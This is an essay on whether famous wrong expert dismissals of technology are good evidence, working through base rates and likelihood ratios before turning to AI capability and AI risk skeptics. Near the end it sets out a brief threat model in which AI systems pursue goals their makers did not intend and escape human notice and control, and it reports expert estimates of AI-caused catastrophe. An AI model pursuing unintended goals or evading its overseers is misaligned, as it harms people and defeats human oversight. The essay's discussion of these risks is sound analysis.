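In the early 1980s Victor Navasky, the editor of The Nation, was preparing a book of expert mistakes. In *Navasky's Satire*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader relayed Navasky's request for examples to readers. Navasky already had Richard Woolley's "utter bilge", a record company's rejection of the Beatles, and a professor's prediction that electric light would vanish when the Paris Exhibition closed. (Nader's column dates the prediction to 1978 instead of 1878.) The book, Penguin Random House's *The Experts Speak*, collects a couple of thousand such mistakes.

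Suppose 2,000 of those errors were dismissals of new capabilities. If experts made 4,000 such dismissals in all, half were wrong, but if they made 200,000, only one percent were. Navasky could have compiled the same book in either case.

Correct dismissals are hard to collect because no event reminds people of them. When a capability does arrive, it makes the news, and people look for those who doubted it. Nader noticed that the press reports predictions widely but seldom checks them afterwards.

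It is difficult to decide what counts as a single dismissal. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines. Every inventor who has tried to build one since then has failed, so the announcement could count as one correct dismissal or as thousands, one for each attempt.

A claim that something will never be done can also be refuted by a single success but not confirmed by any number of failures, so the list of such claims known to be wrong can only grow.

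### What a dismissal is worth

The missing cases also matter to anyone deciding how far to trust a dismissal. Imagine 1,000 capabilities that people are trying to achieve, of which 5 percent will arrive within a few years. That 5 percent is the base rate, meaning how often something happens in the whole class of similar cases. Suppose experts dismiss half of the capabilities that are about to arrive and 90 percent of the others. These percentages are invented, but they give:

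| | Arrive within a few years | Do not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 25 | 855 | 880 |
| Not dismissed | 25 | 95 | 120 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 880 dismissed capabilities, 25 arrive, or 2.8 percent. A dismissal therefore lowers the chance of arrival from 5 percent to 2.8 percent. The experts' dismissals are right 97 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a person who dismissed everything without looking.

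People learn more when these experts don't dismiss a capability. Of the 120 capabilities they don't dismiss, 25 (21 percent) arrive, which is four times the base rate.

The same result follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the capability will soon arrive, and the evidence is a dismissal:

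- Likelihood ratio: 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56
- Odds before the dismissal: 50 to 950, or 0.053
- Odds after it: 0.053 × 0.56 = 0.029, which is a chance of 2.8 percent

If experts dismiss 90 percent of both groups, the likelihood ratio is 1. They then dismiss 45 capabilities that arrive and 855 that don't, and 45 out of 900 is 5 percent, the same as the base rate. Their dismissals are right 95 percent of the time, but a dismissal gives no information about whether a capability will arrive.

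The famous cases bear on only one of the three numbers in this calculation, the share of imminent capabilities that experts dismiss. Fission and the intercontinental missile are good evidence that this share is well above zero. But they are no help in estimating how often experts dismiss things that don't arrive, or how many capabilities arrive in the first place. With the other two numbers held fixed, the famous cases can change the answer only this much:

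| Share of imminent capabilities that experts dismiss | Chance of arrival after a dismissal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 5.5% |

Even if experts had dismissed every breakthrough in history, a newly dismissed capability would have only a 5.5 percent chance of arriving soon. More examples like Rutherford's could be a reason to ignore dismissals, but not to treat them as evidence that a breakthrough is near.

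The base rate matters much more. If 30 percent of the capabilities sought in a fast-moving field arrive within a few years, one that the same experts dismiss still has a 19 percent chance of arriving in that time. The field's recent pace is therefore a better guide to whether a dismissal is right than famous cases such as Newcomb's remarks on aeroplanes.

### Rules of thumb

Several writers have proposed simpler rules. Arthur C. Clarke's first law, which Fabius Maximus reprints in its original context, is that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, but when he "states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." Clarke offered the law as a lesson from Rutherford's mistake, and joked that "elderly" means over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics.

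With a base rate of 5 percent, a dismissal could be "very probably wrong" only if experts were more than 19 times as likely to dismiss an imminent capability as any other. They would have to reject, say, 95 percent of imminent capabilities and less than 5 percent of the rest. Their advice would then be very useful to investors, who could profit by doing the opposite.

Clarke was writing about what is possible at all, though, not about the next few years. Without a deadline, events can show that something is possible but never that it is impossible, so his law is bound to look good over time. It still fails for perpetual motion, and it doesn't help in judging a claim that something is decades away.

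The biochemist and science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov accepted his friend Clarke's law but added an exception in February 1977. As *Asimov's Corollary* (2025) quotes it, when the lay public rallies "with great fervor and emotion" round an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Asimov reasoned that people believe what comforts them. If an idea would be popular whether or not it was true, its popularity is poor evidence for it.

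The blog post applies the corollary to the beliefs that vaccines cause autism, that mobile phones cause cancer and that climate change is a hoax. Scientists could check all three against existing data, as they checked cold fusion. The corollary is less reliable for forecasts. Newspapers greeted the splitting of lithium in 1932 with great fervour, and Rutherford denounced their hopes of getting useful energy from atoms, but people eventually got it.

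The astronomer Carl Sagan made the same point as the calculation, that even if people laugh at every genius, most of the people they laugh at may not be geniuses. The longer passage on Quotewise shows that he was answering people who defend fringe beliefs by pointing to ridiculed geniuses. He replied that people had laughed at Columbus, Robert Fulton and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* traces the line to his book *Broca's Brain*.

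Columbus is an awkward example for Sagan to use, because the scholars who advised against the voyage correctly thought Asia was much too far away to reach by sailing west. Columbus survived because he reached a continent that neither he nor they had expected.

### Rules that are almost always right

In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a security guard who hears noises at night, decides that they are always the wind, and eventually stops checking. The guard is right 99.9 percent of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Alexander makes the same point about a doctor who tells everyone to take two aspirin and a futurist who says that no invention will change anything.

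These characters are extreme versions of the experts who dismiss 90 percent of both groups. They dismiss everything, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and their excellent record comes entirely from the base rate.

Alexander also explains how such people might come to dominate a profession. He imagines a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. She punishes honest volcanologists, who sometimes raise false alarms, and promotes members of a cult who secretly consult a rock bearing the words "the volcano is not erupting." Five centuries later all the royal advisers are cultists, and the volcano erupts. The cultists would have had about a 61 percent chance of a perfect record until then.

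Agreement among such experts creates false confidence. In the invented example, one dismissal lowers the chance of arrival from 5 percent to 2.8 percent. If five experts judge the question independently and all dismiss it, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. But if four of them repeat the first, it stays at 2.8 percent. The three American scientists who backed Rutherford in the newspapers the next day endorsed the technical limits he had described, so they added much less evidence than three independent opinions would have.

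One of Alexander's examples shows how hard it is to score these rules. He mocks a skeptic who correctly condemned ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment and then condemned the antidepressant fluvoxamine just as fiercely. An early trial had suggested that fluvoxamine worked, but later American trials mostly found no benefit, so the skeptic may have been right both times.

Experts also doubt some new technologies and accept others. Kelvin doubted aeroplanes but believed in wireless, and Chanute doubted commercial aircraft but expected people to fly. Experts sometimes give reasons that other people can check, too. Newcomb's readers could have noticed that he had left speed out of his scaling law, even if they didn't know how often astronomers are right about flying machines.

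### Fourteen scientists on atomic energy

To estimate how often experts dismiss imminent capabilities, somebody could take one breakthrough and count everyone who gave an opinion beforehand, hopeful or not. Badash and colleagues make this possible for atomic energy, because they were writing a history of the whole debate and not a list of blunders. They quote or report fourteen scientists who commented publicly between January 1933 and the news of fission:

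| View of usable atomic energy | Scientists |
|---|---|
| Dismissive | Rutherford, Rabi, La Mer, Lind, Einstein, Eddington, Bohr, Dickinson |
| Hopeful or open | Compton, Sheldon, Lawrence, Landau, Joliot-Curie |
| Mixed | Brasch |

Eight of the fourteen were dismissive. Without the two chemists, La Mer and Lind, six of twelve were, which happens to match the half in the invented example.

The count depends heavily on how one reads the remarks. Rutherford may have been talking only about what was possible with the means then available, and Rabi, La Mer and Lind were agreeing with him. If these four don't count as dismissive, only four of the fourteen do. Two other physicists were hopeful in private. Szilard kept his idea for a chain reaction secret, and John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his laboratory notebook in January 1939 that he had considered a self-sustaining neutron reaction "a main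 hope" since 1932–35. But he wrote this the day after detecting fission, so hindsight may have influenced him.

Some of the optimists based their hopes on methods that never became a source of power. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, had faith in particle accelerators, and MIT was building a ten-million-volt generator. Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin doubted that accelerators would bring any benefit soon, but had higher hopes for his own experiments on a Swiss mountain, where he used lightning to drive the particles.

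Historians also have more to quote from famous people, and the fourteen remarks concern only one breakthrough. To estimate how often experts dismiss technologies that fail, a researcher would need a similar count for cases such as Brasch's lightning.

### How often technology jumps

In the AI Impacts study of sudden jumps in technology, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) contained at least one clear jump worth more than a century of earlier progress. Ten events caused all of these jumps.

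*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten, which include an Egyptian pyramid, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Some of these large jumps were of little use. The Great Eastern ran at a loss for years, and the first cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and worked for only about a month.

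Because AI Impacts chose these cases for the size of the jump, they are a fairer place to look for mistaken dismissals than a book of blunders. Experts had doubted at least three of the ten:

- **Nuclear weapons** released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any earlier explosive. Bohr had doubted that anyone would build one.
- **The R-7 missile** could cross an ocean at about 10,000 knots. Vannevar Bush had said that such a rocket would be impossible for many years.
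- **A superconductor** discovered in 1987 worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. Physicists had understood the standard theory, from 1957, to rule out anything above about 30 degrees.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 counts against the pattern of expert dismissal, since even William Pickering had accepted in 1910 that one might be possible. We cannot find out what the Egyptians thought about the pyramid, but a search of newspapers and letters could probably settle most of the other cases.

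A jump need not surprise people who watch the right trend. A ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that someone who followed the steady improvement of rockets could have seen the jump coming. Experts can also be surprised when there is no jump. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the aircraft speed record before 1956.

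The 32 percent is too high for technology in general, since AI Impacts had picked technologies that were likely to have made sudden jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had jumped at some point and that 12 of the 50, or 24 percent, had made a big jump.

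Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study replied that it had measured seven of the technologies Sempere considered big jumps and confirmed only three. Sempere guessed that about four of his 50 technologies would pass the study's stricter test. He put the chance of such a jump at roughly one in a thousand per technology per year. That rate covers only sudden leaps, and most new capabilities probably arrive without one.

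### Forecasts recorded in advance

The best evidence would come from dismissals collected before anyone knew how they would turn out. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for predictions about politics and economics, gathering 82,361 of them from 284 experts. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15 percent of the events the experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27 percent of the events they considered certain did not.

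Tetlock concluded that the experts did little better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, but their dismissals were not worthless. Most of his questions offered three possible outcomes, one of which had to occur, so the average outcome had a 33 percent chance. If the outcomes the experts dismissed were typical, about 33 percent of them should have occurred, but only 15 percent did. Econlib (2005) adds that the questions were controversial, so the results don't show that experts are overconfident where they have reached a solid consensus.

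Nobody seems to have done the same for technology by sampling experts' statements that something would never happen, or would not happen for decades, and then checking whether those statements proved correct. The AI surveys and tournaments recorded forecasts in advance, but they cover only one field and a few years.

The closest substitute is a series of Japanese government surveys that began in 1971. About every five years, a panel drew up hundreds of possible advances and asked experts when each would be realised. The experts then saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about twenty years after each survey:

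| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The surveys looked thirty years ahead, so some topics still had time left, and "partly realised" is a broad category. Even so, the share of topics fully realised after twenty years fell steadily, which does not fit well with the idea that experts are usually too pessimistic. Experts had expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and widespread industrial use of room-temperature superconductors by 2008. In every survey they also postponed the date for preventing cancer from spreading through the body.

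They could be too pessimistic as well. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. When they answered, just before Dolly was announced in February 1997, she had probably been alive for months. Yokoo blames the method of publishing the median date, which hides the answers of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

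Yokoo found that topics the experts expected early were generally more likely to be realised, so their dates carried information, unlike the fixed answers on Alexander's rocks. But the assessors did not compare the expected years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had been realised. The surveys therefore can't show how many advances came much sooner than the experts expected.

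Researchers may still be able to test fairly how often experts are wrong when they say a technology will never arrive. *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, has a section on topics that many respondents thought would not be realised. Its forecasts ran to 2025, so the forecast period has ended. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a new assessment of topics from the 1990s surveys, including the sixth. Researchers could compare the two and count how many of the doubted topics were realised, although the panel is unlikely to have listed anything it thought absurd.

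## Whether the record counts against AI capability skeptics

Nobody has counted how often experts are wrong when they say a technology will never arrive, but people still cite the famous cases against capability skeptics, who doubt that AI will soon be able to do a particular task. The two most careful versions of this argument are in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person.

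### What Yudkowsky and Russell conclude

Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away and Fermi's doubts about the chain reaction to argue that an expert who says "fifty years" is mostly reporting that they can't see how to do it. That may be equally true fifty years before the event and two years before, so listeners can't tell from the remark how close the event is. He doesn't conclude that a breakthrough is near whenever experts call it distant, and he points out that people also said flight was decades away when it was. If he is right, the likelihood ratio of a dismissal is close to 1, and hearing one should hardly change anyone's estimate.

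Yudkowsky gives two main reasons why experts dismiss breakthroughs shortly before they happen. A breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in a field know, and most experts aren't among them. Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have. He asked on Twitter how long it takes before one student can reproduce in a week a neural-network result that the whole field could barely achieve at first. The most common answer was five years.

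Russell uses Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea the next day to argue that a problem can go from apparently impossible to essentially solved within 24 hours. He thought AGI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, and that nobody could say when they would come. The history supports him on that point, but "essentially solved" goes too far, because Szilard knew of no element that would sustain a chain reaction, and Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission came more than five years later.

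A newer example dates from August 2026, when Anthropic announced a paper about prime numbers by an unreleased version of Claude. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The same month, the essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about three months later. Both statements described the present and may have been fair when they appeared, but anyone who took them as forecasts was badly misled.

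### The replies

One reader answered Yudkowsky by comparing breakthroughs to rolls of a 20-sided die. The expected wait for a 1 is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If breakthroughs are that unpredictable, an expert can correctly put the average wait at fifty years and still see the breakthrough within two. That would happen to about 4 percent of such forecasts, and they would look as foolish as Wilbur Wright's. The forecasts would still be informative, because an average wait of fifty years implies a 2 percent chance of success in the next year, while an average wait of five years implies 18 percent.

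AI's own history also contains many failed promises. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated some sixty Russian sentences, and one of the project's leaders suggested that machine translation might be ready in three to five years. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and it was largely right for decades. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring them. Elon Musk said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away. He went on to make much the same prediction every year, as Gary Marcus reminded him in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022).

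More recent forecasts have failed too. *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also records that Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, but OpenAI released a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, nine months after the deadline. McLau was wrong about the date but closer than someone who expected it to take decades.

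Yudkowsky's best anecdote partly favours the skeptics. At a conference, a panel of leading AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 70 percent.

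Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had not been using any real model of future progress. But both answers seem to have been right, so these researchers did well once they had to name a task and a date. Programs passed 90 percent on the schemas in 2019, shortly after the two years were up, and no robot could reliably unload a dishwasher at that point.

The famous cases also come from lists of striking mistakes, so they can't show how often skeptics are wrong. They can't show what is wrong with a particular argument either. Newcomb assumed a fixed speed for his flying machine, and Rutherford didn't know about fission. Neither mistake has anything to do with language models, so a critic of today's skeptics has to examine the reasons those skeptics give.

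### Gary Marcus

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, bases his doubts mainly on AI's trouble with rare events. Neural networks learn from examples, so they handle common situations well and unusual ones badly. He thinks people get through unusual situations by reasoning, which current systems can't do reliably. In 2022 he cited a Tesla that had crashed into a $3 million jet while driving itself across a mostly empty airport. He doubted that seven years would be enough to invent the missing techniques, combine them and get them working outside the laboratory, though he didn't call the problem unsolvable.

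He offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not reach AGI by 2029, and others soon raised the stake to $500,000. Musk had not replied a week later. Marcus named five things AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and say accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
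- Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus would lose his bet if one system could do three of the five tasks. The last, translating proofs into checkable code, now looks like the weakest of the five because Claude wrote its proof of the Riemann hypothesis in such code. But writing its own proof is different from translating any proof it is given.

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, including four of the original five. They left out the cook because they didn't want the result to depend on robots. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. He pays $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins, so the terms favour Brundage only if he has at least a 91 percent chance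 of winning.

Three of the ten tasks are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human help. Even if AI does the other seven, Brundage still needs one of these to win. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AI becomes what most people would call extremely capable.

Forecasters rated the two bets differently. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. But a related forecast on the same page gave a 96 percent chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030. By that estimate, he would almost certainly lose the bet he had offered Musk, unless the tasks needed several separate systems.

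Marcus has kept most of his views since then. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026), he described a hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival, though he noted that it was built for one purpose and that the approach is "not a panacea". The Riemann proof partly fits this view, since Claude wrote the steps and Lean checked them by explicit rules, but Lean didn't find the proof. When people credited neurosymbolic methods for the success of coding agents, a reader of his newsletter objected that ordinary software wrapped round a language model shouldn't count. If it does count, it is hard to see what result could be evidence against the theory.

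In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November 2026, Marcus repeated his 2023 warnings that language models were unreliable, that no company would keep a technical lead and that profits would be hard to make. He allowed that there was "an argument that things are improving", but thought they might not improve fast enough to justify the money. The Riemann proof came a week later. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing". He added that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone, and that it did not mean AGI had arrived.

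Alpöge's account of guiding Claude supports the remark about working alone. But that remark is about what is possible with present means, and the next model could make it out of date. Marcus doubts what AI can do, but he is still concerned about its dangers. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reports that he called for more than voluntary safeguards.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

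The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that they had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He had thought a home robot able to handle clutter and steps might reach the laboratory by 2026, and delivery robots might carry parcels through the front door in demonstrations by 2025, but neither had happened.

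He also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. He counts this forecast as correct because of language models, whose key paper came out in 2017, but admits that he had no idea they would be the next big thing. Language models are themselves a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge might not give him full credit.

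In most of his predictions, Brooks gives a year and forecasts that something will happen "no earlier than" then. Such a forecast fails only if the capability arrives early, so he also scores a success if it arrives fifty years later or never. For example, he gave 2036 as the earliest date for a permanent colony on Mars. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) calls that date wildly optimistic but still expects to mark the prediction as "not wrong". His scorecard is therefore good evidence that he hasn't dismissed capabilities shortly before they arrived, but weaker evidence that he can predict when they will arrive.

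Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis is the hardest to score. In 2018 he wrote that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would take passengers between any two points they chose, even within a limited area. Waymo now does this in several cities. Brooks objects that people at the company still help the cars remotely. This help mattered during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at some of the darkened traffic lights, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. His objection is reasonable, but most passengers would probably say that the forecast had failed.

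In the summer of 2026 he loosened the test for another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts cars with remote helpers as driverless, which makes it easier for the prediction to fail, but he still expects to be right. He also scored six other predictions early. Five were "no earlier than" dates that he now considers safe. The sixth, that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, proved too optimistic. That left 19 predictions open.

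Brooks's successful predictions are mostly about robots and spaceflight, and he makes fewer definite claims about language models. He predicts that through 2035 they will need other software to keep them "boxed in", because they produce text that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. He accepts that coding assistants have made real progress. Over the same period, he expects the hands of humanoid robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data to teach them, and says that no robot can sense and control force well enough to help a frail person out of bed.

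### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve quickly but argue that the economic effects will take decades. Companies have to build products from the methods, people have to learn to use those products, and organisations and laws have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took about forty years to raise factory productivity substantially because owners first had to redesign their factories.

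Brooks makes a similar argument in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to become a solid demonstration, often twenty or more for software to spread widely, and over fifty for a technology to reshape the economy. He saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and they are still rare. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these periods, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. The warning is fair, but it doesn't answer the reader, because technologies spread at different speeds and software can run on machines people already own.

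An AI proof of a famous theorem is not evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's kind of skepticism. Their view can be tested, because it would be wrong if AI transformed most of the economy within a few years, but that evidence would take time to appear.

### Which claims can fail

| Claim | What supports it | Deadline | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: AI will not do three of five tasks | Weakness on rare events | End of 2029 | One system does three |
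| Marcus, 2026: AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone | The need for Alpöge's guidance | None | The same model can do it without guidance |
| Brooks, 2018: no generally available dexterous robot hands | Forty years of slow progress | Before 2030 | Companies sell them widely by then |
| Brooks, 2025: humanoid hands stay "pathetic" | The wrong training data | Through 2035 | Uncertain, because "pathetic" is vague |
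| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: economic change takes decades | Slow adoption | Not exact | AI transforms the economy within years |

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against the second row, which concerns only present models. It is weaker against the others because they give a mechanism that critics can check. The first and third rows also have fairly clear deadlines.

Unlike the old anecdotes, the forecasts recorded since 2021 concern AI itself, include the questions where forecasters were right, and in many cases give a probability. They show that people badly underestimated progress on tests in 2021 and 2022 but did much better for 2025. This record counts against skeptics who expect test scores to stall soon, but the improvement means that the errors of 2021 don't discredit every later forecast.

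A well-designed set of forecasts can reveal both excessive skepticism and excessive optimism. For 2026, Planned Obsolescence chose two tasks in each of five areas, an easier one with about an 80 percent chance of success and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. One of the easier tasks was playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. The forecaster was probably too skeptical if AI did most of the harder tasks, and too optimistic if it failed most of the easier ones. Rutherford's remark can't reveal either bias because it is a single forecast with no stated probability.

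### From tests to jobs

Success on tests may not carry over to work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar-exam questions. A test question usually contains everything needed to answer it and has a known solution. An employee often has to find out what the problem is, remember what a client said last month and notice when a request makes no sense. Companies also have little reason to publicise tests on which their models make no progress, so the best-known scores may overstate how much the models have improved.

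Reliability also matters more at work than on a test. A model that gets 96 percent of answers right has done very well on a test, but the same accuracy leaves eight errors in a ledger of 200 entries. If nobody knows where they are, an accountant may have to check every entry, which can take nearly as long as doing the work.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how a researcher at Epoch AI tried models on tasks from their own job. One task was to copy an interactive web page for a complicated economic model. The AI built a page that worked, but the researcher couldn't use it because it was full of factual mistakes and had parts missing. The researcher estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would succeed on its first try by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by late 2027.

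The gap between AI models' test scores and their commercial results doesn't always favour the skeptics, however. One forecaster's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. Customers evidently found uses for models that had improved less than expected, although Marcus's warning was mostly about profit rather than revenue.

Open-ended research is harder to judge. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Some work on improving AI fits that description, since a programmer can immediately measure whether new code runs faster. But choosing a research question is harder to test, and in 2026 agents that could do all the engineering still produced papers that the original researchers rejected.

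## Whether the record counts against AI risk skeptics

An AI that could choose good research questions and answer them would prove many capability skeptics wrong, but it wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. Risk skeptics doubt that advanced AI threatens a catastrophe, whatever it can do. Newcomb, Rutherford and the other famous doubters misjudged whether something could be done, so their mistakes don't directly count against people who doubt that advanced AI would do great harm.

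### From capability to catastrophe

To get from Newcomb's mistake to a catastrophe caused by AI, a person needs at least four premises:

1. AI will soon outdo people at the things that bring power, such as research, persuasion and hacking.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. People will not notice and stop them in time.
4. The result will be a catastrophe and not just an expensive accident.

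The famous cases bear only on the first premise, because they are a reason not to rely on experts who call a capability distant.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much that premise matters. It gives AI experts' median answers, from May and June 2026, to a question about AI killing more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

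| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If a typical expert went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress, their estimate of the risk by 2100 would rise fivefold, from 2 to 10 percent. But somebody who accepts rapid progress and still puts the risk at 0.1 percent, or at 90, must disagree with the panel about other premises. For example, some panel members expected smaller disasters to push governments into action before a larger one could happen. The median expert did expect smaller disasters, and gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

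### When scientists dismissed a danger

Scientists have also dismissed dangers, and these cases are a closer comparison. In 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested to a colleague, who published the remark, that the right detonator might send a wave of atomic explosions through all matter and turn the earth into helium. As Badash and colleagues recount, Aston raised a similar possibility in 1922, that all the water on earth might detonate at once and turn the planet into a new star, but he thought this "too remote to be considered seriously". A newspaper's writers had wanted to suppress research that might release atomic energy, and Aston compared them to apelike ancestors who grumbled about fire.

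Millikan's assurance was much broader. In 1927 the Bishop of Ripon suggested, not quite seriously, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. Millikan blamed such fears mainly on Soddy. He answered that the creator had put some foolproof elements into the world and that man was "powerless to do any titanic physical damage", citing Aston's measurements of atomic weights as evidence.

During World War II, Edward Teller worried that the heat of a fission bomb might start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, the head of the bomb project's theoretical division. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as later saying it would have been better to "accept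 the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument against ignition in August 1946, a year after the first bombs. Fusion can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The gain would come mostly from nitrogen nuclei fusing together. The main loss comes from hot electrons, which radiate energy that escapes through the transparent air. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react almost every time they collide. Even so, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were 1.6 times the gains. By their figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, whereas the bomb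 dropped on Hiroshima split less than a kilogram.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, found a runaway reaction unlikely but recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and there were few measurements to base it on. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that no bomb could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

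| Dismissed danger | Grounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aston, 1922: the oceans detonate | None stated | Correct |
| Rutherford, 1922: atoms break up disastrously | It would have happened already | Correct about the planet, wrong about bombs |
| Millikan, after 1927: any "titanic" damage | Most elements are stable | Correct about the planet, wrong about bombs |
| Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946: the air ignites | Losses exceed gains | Correct |

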